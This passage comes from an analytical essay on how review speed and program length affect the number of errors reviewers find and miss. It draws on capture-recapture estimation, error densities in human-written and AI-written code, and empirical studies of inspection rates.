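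For long programs, this disagreement is easier to see in the number of errors found than in the number missed. With the ceiling in place, reviewers find 10.6 errors in 400 lines, 17.4 in 800, 23.6 in 1,600 and 28.0 in 3,200. The total levels off near cdkB, which is 33.6. Under the linear formula, the total rises to 53 and then falls to zero.

An exponential curve can also overestimate detection at high review speeds. Ghylin and colleagues allow for time that an inspector doesn't spend searching, and a reviewer likewise needs some time to read a line before checking it. Suppose this takes three seconds per line. At 100 lines an hour, 33 of the 36 seconds per line remain for checking, and detection falls only from 67 to 66 percent. At 800 lines an hour, only 1.5 of the 4.5 seconds remain, and detection falls from 22 to 8 percent, so the reviewer finds about 11 errors in the 3,200-line program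 instead of 28. At 1,200 lines an hour, no time remains for checking and the reviewer finds nothing, much as McCann's line predicts near that speed.

As the work gets longer, the number of errors found therefore either levels off or declines, depending on how detection changes at speeds well above the recommended ones. Detection at those speeds also affects whether a hurried reviewer should skim everything or read only part of the text properly.

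### Visual search and understanding

*The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (Koopman, 1956) ties its formula to visual detection, where separate glimpses are essentially independent trials. The formula was not meant to cover every kind of detection. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) describes the exponential assumption as fairly realistic in many military uses but as having definite drawbacks in others. Applying the formula to code requires a different idea of what the reviewer is searching for.

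Too little time to look at each line cannot be the only reason detection falls as reviewers read faster. In eye-tracking research, a fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one point. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), a study of how people review code labelled as AI-written, counts pauses of more than 200 milliseconds as fixations and takes them as a sign of active processing. At 800 lines an hour, four times the maximum rate that inspection rules usually allow for individual preparation, a reviewer has 4.5 seconds per line, enough for about 20 such fixations.

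The reviewer may instead be searching through the ways the line could be wrong. A programmer looking at a loop can ask what happens if the list is empty, if two users run it at once or if the last item gets skipped. Each question takes time, and only one may expose the error. If the reviewer picks questions in no particular order, the chance of asking the right one rises with time roughly as it does in random search. This would also explain the ceiling, since finding some errors requires knowing a fact that the reviewer doesn't know.

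This version still treats each line separately, and programmers don't read that way. *First Come First Served* cites an eye-tracking study in which people read source code less linearly than ordinary prose. *Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods* (2019) describes one earlier study in which programmers read from top to bottom only about 49 percent of the time, and another in which experts read less linearly than novices.

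Reviewers also build an understanding of the whole before they look for faults. *Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods* summarises an experiment in which programmers tended to read a whole piece of code first and then concentrate on certain parts. Those who spent longer on thorough reading found the defect more efficiently. This conflicts with a constant detection rate, because the early minutes make the later ones more productive. A reviewer who runs out of time during the first reading would lose the most productive part of the review. Detection would then fall more sharply with speed than the exponential curve suggests, at least near the pace where the first reading takes all the available time.

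Errors that involve several passages can be harder to find because each passage may look correct alone. For example, one function may return a distance in metres while another, a thousand lines away, expects feet. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes research that found a correlation between reviewers' working memory and their success at finding such delocalised defects. The research also found that larger and more complex changes made reviewers perform worse.

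Length could matter more for errors that a reviewer can see only by examining two separate passages. A small extension of the model to these errors assumes that random search covers each passage independently and that the reviewer remembers the first on reaching the second. The probability of detection is then the square of the probability for a single passage. With k = 300 and no ceiling, it is 90 percent at 100 lines an hour, 28 percent at 400 and 10 percent at 800, compared with 95, 53 and 31 percent for errors confined to one line.

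If every error were of this kind, a reviewer with four hours would find about 19 in an 800-line program, 18 in a 1,600-line one and 13 in a 3,200-line one. The number found would fall as programs got longer, instead of levelling off. Even these figures are optimistic, because reviewers forget, and they have more to remember in a longer program.

Arguments and proofs probably contain a larger share of such errors than routine code does. The only flaw in a proof step can be that it relies on a condition the author dropped ten pages earlier. A reader who understands the proof's structure may go straight to that condition, while one who checks each sentence in isolation may never notice the error. Evidence from code may also not apply directly to arguments and proofs. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* reports a study that found distinct neural representations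 for reviewing code, understanding code and reviewing English prose.

By contrast, detection falls more slowly for a skilled reviewer than under random search, because a skilled reviewer who is short of time can skip the least suspicious lines first. Eye-tracking studies cited in *First Come First Served* suggest that calls to other functions and control-flow statements, which determine what the program does next, attract particular attention. *Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods* describes research showing that experts focus on defects more than novices do.

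Random search with a ceiling is therefore a reasonable starting point for errors that a reviewer can recognise in one place. For errors that depend on understanding the whole work, it probably understates how much detection falls when the reviewer hurries. Its parameters, k and c, describe a particular reviewer on particular material, so their values for code have to come from software review studies that record both speed and detection.

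## How many errors there are, and how missed ones are estimated

To measure a reviewer's detection probability, p, a researcher has to know how many errors the code contained, including those the reviewer missed. A review log gives only the density of errors found, which is the true error density, d, times p. Many combinations of d and p produce the same figure, so two teams that each review 1,600 lines and report 16 errors, or 10 per thousand lines, could have missed different numbers of errors.

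| | Clean code, read well | Poor code, read badly |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per thousand lines before review | 12.5 | 50 |
| Detection probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Errors before review | 20 | 80 |
| Errors reported | 16 | 16 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 64 |

The logs are identical, but one team missed 16 times as many errors as the other. More logs of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the product but wouldn't separate its two factors. Trends are just as ambiguous. In some often-cited charts from Cisco, the density of errors found falls as reviewers speed up. This could mean that reviewers miss more errors when they go faster, or that they go faster when the code has fewer errors.

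Some companies judge their reviews by the density of errors found. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes a rule that treats an unusually high count as a sign of a poor document and an unusually low one as a sign of a poor inspection. The rule is reliable only if error density is roughly the same in every document. Otherwise, a good document can be inspected again because few errors were found, while a bad one passes because careless reviewers missed many of its errors. Fixed limits also tempt inspectors to stop once they have found an acceptable number of errors.

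Separating d from p takes a second source of information. Researchers plant errors, wait for later discoveries or compare what two reviewers found.

### Planted errors

A researcher can add a known number of errors to the code and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 15 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection probability is 0.75. If they also report 30 genuine errors, the code probably held 30/0.75 = 40 genuine ones, and they missed 10.

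This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the genuine ones. If reviewers actually find half of the genuine errors, the code held 60 and they missed 30, three times the estimate. Planted errors may well be easier to find, because the simplest way to make one is to change an existing line, for instance by turning a plus into a minus. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, catalogued 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over 18 months. Only 10 percent were wrong arithmetic or wrong comparisons. Another 18 percent were missing code for some kind of input the program was supposed to handle. A researcher can imitate missing code by deleting some, but the gap has to look natural.

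Genuine errors can also be related, as when a programmer misunderstands something and repeats the mistake. The planted errors in the documents Briand and colleagues used were deliberately independent of one another. The bias can also run the other way, because errors that a researcher takes from a project's repair history have usually escaped at least one check already and so may be harder to find than average.

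### Errors found later

A researcher can instead count the errors that reviewers missed but that were found later, in testing and use. Vallespir and Nichols (2012), in *An Analysis of Code Defect Injection and Removal in PSP*, did this with logs from a training course in which programmers record every error they make and when they find it. On average, the 80 programmers caught 62 percent of their known coding errors by reviewing their own code, 17 percent when they compiled it and 21 percent in testing. The share caught in review varied widely between programmers, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points.

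These figures leave out errors that nobody found. If testing caught only half of the errors that reached it, another 21 remained for every 100 known ones. Review would then have caught 51 percent of errors rather than 62 percent, and missed 59 rather than 38. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections of code and design documents caught an average of 57 percent of errors. This average is too high to the extent that the underlying studies counted only known errors.

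Waiting longer improves the estimate of missed errors, but the wait can be very long. Paina and colleagues modelled how quickly maintainers were fixing bugs in the code as it stood in January 2025. They estimate that the number fixed will grow from 2,457 after 18 months to between 5,200 and 5,900 within five years and between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten. If reviewers had caught 5,000 other errors before release, their detection rate would appear to be 67 percent after 18 months and about 35 to 41 percent after ten years.

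Tests can also miss the same errors as reviewers. For *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild ten Linux utilities from their manuals. Its version of the text viewer less accepted eleven command-line options that did nothing. Four audits by AI agents missed this, as did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Its version of make, a tool that builds programs from source code, passed all its agent-written tests and more than 20 audits, yet could at first build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found this out when they tried to build the Linux kernel and other real software with it. A study that relied only on the agents' tests to find errors the audits had missed would have rated those audits far too highly.

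### Overlap between two reviewers

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software researchers adopted the method in 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Two reviewers read the same code independently, and an error that both find counts as a recapture.

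Suppose that one reviewer finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a detection probability of one half. If 10 errors are half of the total, there are 20. In general the estimate is

n₁n₂/m₁₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found and m₁₂ is the number they share. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so they missed an estimated 4.

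Small counts make the estimate unstable. With 5 shared errors instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24, with 7 missed; with 7 shared, it would be about 17, with 2 missed. The statistician Chapman corrected for small samples by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result, which gives a total of 19.4 with 6 shared errors. His version also works when the reviewers share no errors, where the simple formula divides by zero. In simulations of two-person code inspections, El-Emam and Laitenberger found it the best of six estimators for deciding whether to inspect again, and better than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

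The method requires a record of which errors each reviewer found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) finds that data from several inspected items are essential when records lack this information.

Even with complete records, the formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that the code has 10 easy errors, which each reviewer finds with probability 0.75, and 35 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.10. On average, each reviewer finds 7.5 easy errors and 3.5 hard ones, for a total of 11. Both find the same 5.6 easy errors and 0.35 hard ones, for a total of about 6. The formula again estimates about 20 errors, 4 of them missed, but the code has 45 and the reviewers missed 29.

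The reviewers agree so often because both find the easy errors, and this overlap makes the formula's estimate too low. When two equally able reviewers work independently, the estimate is close to the true total multiplied by the ratio of the square of the average detection probability to the average of the squared probabilities. This ratio is 1 if all errors are equally easy to find and smaller otherwise. In the example it is 0.45. The estimate is too high when reviewers specialise, for instance when one looks mainly for security holes and the other for wrong calculations, because they find few of the same errors.

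Briand and colleagues tested six estimators, some of which allow for errors of unequal difficulty, on requirements documents with a known number of planted errors. The estimates were generally too low, and none was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. The best estimator for three inspectors was typically 27 percent too low. Since the errors already found are known, the whole shortfall is in the estimate of missed errors. If reviewers found 16 errors and the estimated total is 20 but the true total is 27, they missed 11 errors rather than 4. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* tested the method on errors that occurred naturally in student projects. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, so a fixed correction would not have worked for both.

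The problem is worse for AI reviewers. Paina and colleagues ran the model GPT-5.6 Luna repeatedly on the same 20 projects. Each run reported 2,774 bugs on average, 57 percent of which also appeared in another run. Two runs therefore give an overlap estimate of 2,774/0.57, or about 4,900 bugs. But the same model reported more than 6,600 when they set it to reason for longer, and a panel of AI judges confirmed most of the findings it checked across the models tested. Adding a different model only partly helps. Other models found 87 percent of the maintainers' bugs that Luna had caught in all nine runs considered, but only 5 percent of those it had never caught.

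Comparing Luna with the maintainers gives a much higher total. Luna found 2,774 bugs but only 7.6 percent of those the maintainers fixed, so the estimated total is 2,774/0.076, or about 36,500. This is probably too high, because the model and the maintainers tend to find different kinds of bugs. The projects contain about 1.14 million lines, so the two overlap estimates are roughly 4 and 32 bugs per thousand lines.

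### Densities in human and AI code

Halving the error density d halves the number of missed errors at every length but doesn't change the growth exponent. The density still matters to anyone deciding whether a program needs more review. Published figures for it differ mainly because researchers count different things.

McCann quotes an older industry average from Capers Jones of 50 errors per thousand lines of new code. The same article gives 80 per thousand lines for repairs, but it calculates this by treating the 8 percent chance of a bad repair as an error rate per line. That is correct only if each repair is one line long. With ten-line repairs, the rate would be 8 per thousand lines.

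Released code has far fewer known errors per line, since testing and use have already exposed many. The bugs reported by Paina and colleagues amount to 2.2 per thousand lines. Of 100 checked by hand, 12 were rejected, so the true figure may be slightly lower. The rate varies widely between projects, from about 0.7 in the graph library NetworkX to 10 in the database-language parser SQLGlot. SQLGlot's maintainers made about six times as many changes of all kinds during the same period, and people who work on code more tend to find more of its bugs, so NetworkX doesn't necessarily have fewer bugs per line.

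Most error figures for AI code come from static analysers, programs that check code against a list of rules without running it. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025) used one called SonarQube to check five models' solutions to 4,442 Java tasks. The researchers work for Sonar, which makes SonarQube. The newest model they tested was Claude Sonnet 4.

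| Source | Code | What counts as an error | Per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, in McCann | New code, industry average | Estimated total defects | 50 |
| McCann | Simulated Lockheed Martin project | Found by inspection or testing | 40 |
| Paina and colleagues | 20 open-source projects | Fixed within 18 months | 2.2 |
| Paina and colleagues | The same projects | Estimated fixes within ten years | 6.3–8.2 |
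| Sabra and colleagues | Java from five AI models | Bugs flagged by the analyser | 1.1–2.1 |
| Sabra and colleagues | The same Java code | Flagged issues of every kind | 19–32 |

About nine in ten of the flagged issues are "code smells", such as unused code, which make a program harder to maintain but don't make it malfunction, so they are not errors in Fagan's sense. The count of bugs is much too low to serve as d. SonarQube flagged about one bug for every ten solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, but on tasks that had tests, 23 percent of that model's solutions failed them. An analyser can detect a file that a program never closes, but usually not a formula that calculates the wrong quantity.

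Studies disagree about whether AI-written code has more defects than human-written code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) examined more than 500,000 samples and found that the AI code was generally simpler but had more high-risk security vulnerabilities. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs in AI-written Python than in human solutions. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared public pull requests from five coding agents with human ones and found a similar number of suspicious security patterns per line. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) compared agents with each other and found no significant difference in the median number of issues per thousand changed lines. Pull requests that reach a public project have usually passed some checks already, which may explain part of the similarity.

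The best evidence on recent models comes from testing that doesn't depend on a reviewer. Shafique and colleagues used fuzz testing, which feeds programs random input, to look for crashes and hangs in their AI-written utilities and the standard human versions. They had forbidden the agents to use fuzz testing during development. The AI versions were usually at least as reliable as the human ones, with fewer memory errors but more hangs.

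This result comes from code that AI agents had already audited many times under human supervision, so it is weak evidence about first drafts. Fuzz testing also doesn't detect an option that does nothing. And reliability per program is different from error density, the number of errors per line. The AI version of cat, which prints files, has 439 lines, while the human version has 1,583. If each contained one error, the AI version would have 3.6 times the density.

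### Whether longer work has more errors per line

The earlier value of −0.5 for b, the exponent that relates error density to length, comes from McCann's plots of two Java projects. In those projects, revisions per statement fell roughly with the square root of the size of the class, a unit of Java code that usually has its own file. McCann suggests that programmers edit large classes more often, so they reread them more often and catch more of their own mistakes.

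But McCann had no defect counts for these plots and assumed that revisions would follow the same pattern as defects. A revision may add a feature or rename a variable without fixing an error. One revision can also fix several errors, and an error that nobody notices doesn't lead to a revision.

Dividing by size can also create a downward slope by itself. Suppose every class gets four revisions unrelated to its length, such as its creation and a change to the licence notice, plus one revision for every 100 statements. A class of 100 statements then has 5 revisions, or 0.05 per statement, and a class of 1,000 has 14, or 0.014 per statement. The slope between them is −0.55, which is between the −0.51 and −0.61 in McCann's plots, even though the revisions related to length occur at a constant rate per statement. Random errors in measuring size push the slope in the same direction, because underestimating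 a class's length overstates its revisions per statement.

Syer, Nagappan and colleagues, in *Replicating and Re-evaluating the Theory of Relative Defect-Proneness*, report similar criticism of density studies and avoid the ratio by modelling how the rate of defects depends on size. They first reproduced an earlier result for ten programs in the KOffice suite. The rate of bug fixes grew as size raised to a power between 0.41 and 0.84, which would put b between about −0.6 and −0.2. They then examined Chrome, Eclipse, Firefox and NetBeans, dating each defect from when a programmer introduced it. Defects per line rose with file size up to between 35 and 116 lines, depending on the project, and fell in larger files.

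Even these results count only the defects that somebody found. If defects in large files are harder to find, the number of known defects per line would fall with file size even if d were constant. The results also compare files within a project, not whole programs.

Comparing AI models can be misleading about how errors in code grow with length. In Sabra and colleagues, the model with the longest solutions wrote three times as much code as the one with the shortest and had 44 percent fewer flagged bugs per line, a slope of about −0.5. But both models were given the same tasks, and the one that wrote more was also better at them. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) found more generally that models that pass more tests tend to write longer code. Measuring b would require one model, tasks of many lengths and a count of errors that doesn't depend on review.

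Other recent findings are only suggestive. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that agents and humans differed in their density of suspicious security patterns only in the largest pull requests, where the agents' density was very slightly lower. This is weak evidence against the idea that AI code deteriorates with length faster than human code. But *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* found that AI solutions to the hardest problems sometimes had structural faults that human solutions lacked, and longer tasks are often harder. Shafique and colleagues needed one or two security audits for their smallest utilities and fourteen for `make`, but a longer program has more errors to find even at the same error density.

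The evidence therefore doesn't show whether b is positive or negative, and even modest values considerably change the number of missed errors. With fixed hours and a miss elasticity of 0.3, E is 1.10 if b is −0.2, 1.30 if b is zero and 1.50 if b is +0.2. If reviewers miss 4 errors in 400 lines, they would miss about 18, 24 or 32 in 1,600 lines, respectively, and about 50, 80 or 126 in 4,000.

### Weighting errors by severity

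U counts a misspelled message and a leaked password as one error each. To account for the difference, sort errors into classes and give each class i a weight wᵢ, such as the expected cost of missing one. The weighted total is

Σ wᵢ · dᵢL · mᵢ(L/B),

where dᵢ and mᵢ are the density and the miss probability for that class. SonarQube's labels provide one possible set of classes. Of the bugs it flagged in Claude Sonnet 4's code, Sabra and colleagues report that 14 percent were "blockers", the most severe label, and 28 percent were minor. Among security vulnerabilities, 60 percent were blockers. The labels rank problems but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so the weights still have to come from the people who would bear the cost.

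In the earlier example, hurried reviewers miss 24 of the 32 errors in a 1,600-line program. Suppose that one error in 20 is serious and does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one. The next table shows the weighted total of missed errors for three probabilities of missing a serious error. The number of ordinary errors missed is adjusted to keep U, the total number missed, at 24.

| Miss probability for serious errors | Serious errors missed | Ordinary errors missed | Weighted total |
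|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 23.4 | 87 |
| 0.75 | 1.20 | 22.8 | 143 |
| 0.95 | 1.52 | 22.5 | 174 |

The probability that a reviewer misses an error may depend increasingly on the error's class as AI takes over some of the checking. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Seventy-one percent agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. Reviewers who make this shift may catch more design errors but miss more slips in individual lines.

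Whether that is a good trade depends on which errors the AI reviewer catches. In Paina and colleagues, wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 19 percent of the agents' findings, nearly twice their share of the maintainers' fixes. Missing code for a supported input made up 8 percent of the findings, less than half its share of the fixes. An AI reviewer that followed this pattern would remove many local errors, so omissions would make up a larger share of the errors left for people to find.

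The growth exponent of the weighted total is an average of the exponents for each class, weighted by each class's share of that total. In the middle row of the table, serious errors make up 5 percent of the missed errors but 84 percent of the weighted total. If the miss elasticity is 0.1 for serious errors and 0.3 for ordinary ones, the number of missed errors grows with an exponent of 1.29 and the weighted total grows with an exponent of 1.13.

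## What studies of review speed measured

Estimating the miss elasticity ε requires both review speeds and the share of errors found, but most studies of code record only a speed and a count of errors. The largest data sets that include that share come from a training course.

### Programmers reviewing their own work

Vallespir and Nichols studied the Personal Software Process, a course in which programmers write ten small programs. From the seventh program on, the programmers review their own designs and code before compiling. Paulk compared the speed of each review with its effectiveness, the percentage of eventually known errors that it caught, and left out programs with no errors to catch.

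Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs from the course, one of 371 and one of 246. Review speed had a significant effect on the share of errors caught, even after they accounted for each programmer's ability. At 200 lines an hour or slower, reviewers caught nearly two thirds of design errors and more than half of code errors. The dissertation has the matching figures for faster reviews, separately for C and C++ programmers. Ranges show the results with and without outliers.

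| Average share of known errors caught | 200 lines an hour or slower | Faster |
|---|---|---|
| Design reviews, C | 67% | 48% |
| Design reviews, C++ | 57–60% | 50% |
| Code reviews, C | 52–53% | 42% |
| Code reviews, C++ | 53–55% | 44% |

In every row, faster reviewers caught a smaller share of errors than slower ones, by 7 to 19 percentage points, although the gap for C++ designs could be chance. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which uses data from the same kind of course, reports that design reviews caught 53 percent of design errors, which is between Paulk's averages for fast and slow reviews.

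Paulk also fitted regressions, which estimate how effectiveness changes across a range of speeds rather than between two groups. They use hours per thousand lines, so 200 lines an hour is five hours and 100 lines an hour is ten. With program size, programmer ability and writing time held constant, each extra hour per thousand lines added 2 to 3 percentage points to the effectiveness of design reviews and 2 to 4 points to that of code reviews. Slowing a code review from 400 lines an hour to 200 would add 5 to 10 points, and slowing from 200 to 100 would add another 10 to 20.

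The miss elasticity follows from the slope. If each hour per thousand lines adds β to the detection probability and the reviewer spends h hours per thousand lines, then reading one percent faster removes one percent of h and raises the miss probability by βh/100. Dividing by the miss probability gives

ε = βh/m.

At 200 lines an hour, h is 5 hours per thousand lines, and m, the share of errors missed, is about one half for code. The code-review slopes give ε between 0.02 × 5/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.04 × 5/0.5 = 0.4, and their standard errors widen that range to roughly 0.1 to 0.5. At 400 lines an hour, the same fitted lines give 0.1 to 0.2. At 100 lines an hour they give 0.5 to 1.3, but the upper end assumes that reviewers catch 70 percent of errors at that speed. The lower end is more likely, because all reviews at or below 200 lines an hour averaged 52 to 55 percent.

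The regressions explain only 2 to 5 percent of the variance between design reviews and 8 to 10 percent between code reviews. This is partly because the programs are small. A reviewer whose program has two errors can find only 0, 50 or 100 percent of them, and Paulk's distribution has peaks at both 0 and 100. Speed can still have a modest average effect in such noisy data, but the speed of a single review is a poor guide to how many errors it missed.

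The straight line also can't continue to very high speeds. Every review in the faster group took less than five hours per thousand lines, and the average reviewer in that group still caught at least 42 percent of code errors. Even the steepest slope removes only 20 points over five hours, which would leave 22 percent detection with no time spent reviewing. Detection must therefore drop more steeply somewhere above 200 lines an hour, as it does on the random search curve with a ceiling. With the illustrative values used earlier, k = 300 and c = 0.7, that curve gives 54 percent detection at 200 lines an hour. Between 400 and 100 lines an hour, it gains about 4 points for each extra hour spent per thousand lines, close to the steepest of Paulk's slopes. McCann's line gives 85 percent at 200 lines an hour, far above anything in the course data.

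These programmers were checking their own work, so they already understood it but may not have noticed their own misconceptions. Many were still finding a comfortable speed. The effectiveness figures also leave out errors that never surfaced. If one error in ten never surfaced, the range of 0.2 to 0.4 for ε would fall to about 0.16 to 0.33.

### Teams inspecting each other's work

Paulk had less evidence from team projects, and it was less consistent. In one pilot project, five programmers built 15 modules, reviewed their own work and then inspected it as a team. Slower work was associated with catching a significantly larger share of errors in design reviews, design inspections and individual code reviews, but not in team code inspections. The slope for individual code reviews was 0.9 points per extra hour, less than half the smallest slope in the course data.

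With so few modules, the effect of speed is hard to separate from other differences between them. The programmer's identity alone accounted for about 94 percent of the variation in the code inspections. The team also always inspected faster than the limit of 200 lines an hour, while nearly all the individual reviews stayed within it, so neither activity allows a comparison of speeds above and below the limit.

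The other project, a long-running effort to maintain a high-reliability system, had 162 formal code inspections. The 31 that went faster than 250 lines an hour caught 72 percent of known errors on average, and the slower ones caught 61 percent. The difference is not statistically significant. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from Paulk's standard errors runs from about 2 percentage points in favour of slow inspections to 24 in favour of fast ones. Taken at face value, the data suggest that speed did little or no harm.

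Paulk's explanation is that the project had so many other quality controls that they made up for a hurried inspection. Those controls would protect users from errors that inspectors missed, but it's less clear why they would raise the share that the inspectors caught. A simpler possibility is that experienced inspectors went quickly through code they could see was straightforward and slowed down for the rest.

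### Errors found per line

The software industry's most quoted limits on review speed come from a much larger study at the networking company Cisco. Smart Bear Software, which sold the review tool, ran the study and published a summary on the site CM Crossroads. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. The tool recorded lines, hours and errors, but the study did not measure what share of the errors reviewers found. The number of errors found per line dropped sharply when a review covered more than 200 lines, and it also fell as reviewers sped up. Smart Bear recommended reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concluded that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

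The average review in the study covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, so these data include hurried work. But speed is lines divided by hours, and found density is errors found divided by lines, so length alone can create a downward slope, as it may have done in McCann's plots of revisions. Suppose reviewers find five errors in each of two one-hour reviews, one covering 100 lines and the other 500. The first has a found density of 50 errors per thousand lines at 100 lines an hour, and the second has 10 per thousand at 500 lines an hour. The chart would slope down even if the longer file had fewer errors per line and its reviewer caught all of them.

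Smart Bear also reported that reviewers typically find around 15 errors an hour, and more only when the review covers fewer than 150 lines. Random search predicts a constant number per hour at high speed, where the total found levels off at cdkB. If the code held 50 errors per thousand lines, 15 an hour would correspond to a ck of 300, higher than the 210 in the earlier illustration but of the same order. But 15 errors an hour is one every four minutes, and the time spent describing errors could produce a similar limit even if speed had no effect on detection.

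In about 15 percent of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the changes beforehand, and reviewers found barely any errors. Smart Bear considered that the notes might have made reviewers less careful, but after reading 300 of these reviews, it decided that authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes. It therefore took a low density of found errors to mean cleaner code in these reviews, but careless reading in fast or long ones. The article describes no similar check of the fast or long reviews.

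Data from the American space programme have the same weakness. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) examined 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The average inspection covered 35 pages and found 4 major errors and 13 minor ones. Inspectors found fewer errors per page when they had more pages to cover. Meetings had a two-hour limit, so more pages usually meant a faster pace.

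Only 34 of the 203 inspections were of code. The others covered requirements, designs and test documents, which differ greatly in how many errors inspectors find. Kelly and colleagues' fitted curve gives about 1.7 errors per page for requirements and 0.3 for code. If code inspections also tended to cover more pages, mixing the types would produce a downward slope even if pace had no effect. Kelly and colleagues also rejected 11 reports for breaking basic inspection rules, one of which concerns the page rate, so some of the fastest inspections may be missing. Pace had a weaker association with major errors than with minor ones, which is the most useful detail for severity weighting. That would fit a lower ε for serious errors, though it could also reflect how the two kinds are distributed among documents.

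In *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, Shull and Seaman (2008) used data from 2,529 inspections on 81 projects to test whether inspections that followed NASA's recommended page rates still found more errors. Among the records that included a page rate, inspections before 1995 found an average of 15.6 errors when they were within the recommended range and 7.4 when they were not. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, and the difference was not significant. An earlier version of the analysis had found a benefit in both periods. The benefit in the later period disappeared after Shull and Seaman discovered that some NASA centres had entered person-hours where the form asked for the length of the meeting.

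Only 23 of the recent inspections followed the rule, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. With both periods combined, inspections at the recommended rate found more errors per page but fewer per hour of effort. Random search would produce this pattern, because each extra minute on a page finds fewer errors than the last. Shull and Seaman also plotted the results to look for a natural speed limit but found no clear one.

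### Why freely chosen speeds mislead

Reviewers in all of these studies chose their own pace, at least within broad limits, and their reasons can distort the measured relation between speed and detection in either direction.

When reviewers read hard code more slowly, their records can hide the effect of speed. Suppose that in easy code a reviewer catches 70 percent of errors at 200 lines an hour and 60 percent at 400. In hard code, the same reviewer catches 60 percent at 100 lines an hour and 40 percent at 200. If the reviewer reads the easy code at 400 lines an hour and the hard code at 100, they catch 60 percent of the errors in both. The records would show no effect of speed, although doubling the speed lowers the share of errors caught by 10 percentage points in easy code and 20 in hard code. This may have happened in the maintenance project in Paulk.

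Finding errors can also slow a reviewer down, which exaggerates the measured effect of review speed on detection. Suppose a 200-line program has ten errors and takes an hour to read, and each error found takes three minutes to write up. A reviewer who happens to find two errors takes 66 minutes, or 182 lines an hour, and one who finds eight takes 84 minutes, or 143 lines an hour. Both read at the same speed, but in the log the second reviewer appears slower and has found four times as many errors. A similar bias may arise if conscientious reviewers both read slowly and know more about the code.

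A further bias affects studies that measure defects found per line of code, because reviewers may go faster through cleaner code. Studies that measure the share of existing defects that reviewers found avoid this bias, which is a good reason to trust Paulk's figures more than Cisco's, even though Paulk's sample was smaller.

In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) followed 88 inspections of a compiler at Lucent and assigned reviewers and team structures at random. Differences between the reviewers, authors and pieces of code explained much more of the variation in errors found than team size or the number of sessions did. Code length had a correlation of 0.40 with the number of errors found, so on its own it accounted for about 16 percent of the variation. The study did not limit preparation time, so random assignment did not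 remove whatever made reviewers speed up or slow down.

Preparation times were also self-reported. Earlier observation in the same workplace showed that such reports were generally within 20 percent of the true time. Random mistakes in recording time usually make the estimated effect of speed smaller than the true effect, which may explain some of the weak slopes in the team data.

### Experiments that set the pace

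An experimenter can remove most of these biases by setting how quickly people work, but software researchers have rarely done so. Petersen, Rönkkö and Wohlin (2008) ran a controlled experiment on the question in *The impact of time controlled reading on software inspection effectiveness and efficiency*. In *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) used course credit as an incentive in place of money. Their 54 students reviewed a requirements document and wrote test cases for it. Under time pressure, students earned fewer points with every minute they took, from 1.8 times the normal score after five minutes to 0.2 times after 85. Most students worked once with the pressure and once without it, on different documents.

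Students under time pressure found 4.32 errors on average, and the others found 4.77. The hurried students found significantly more errors per hour, 5.90 against about 4.3, which implies that they spent roughly 45 minutes and the others 65. If the unhurried students found half of all the errors, the drop in errors found implies an ε of about 0.25. If they found a quarter, it implies an ε of less than 0.1. The drop is small enough to be chance, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

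Experienced people may cope better with time pressure. Students who had worked in the software industry found slightly more errors under pressure (4.8 against 4.2), while those who hadn't found fewer (4.1 against 5.1). This contrast too could be chance. The students had two tasks to finish, so they may have kept enough time for the review by saving it elsewhere. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) summarises an experiment on manual testing by Mäntylä and a colleague, in which testers under time pressure found significantly fewer defects in total but more per hour. Testers run the program rather than read it, so this result is weak evidence of how large the effect is in review.

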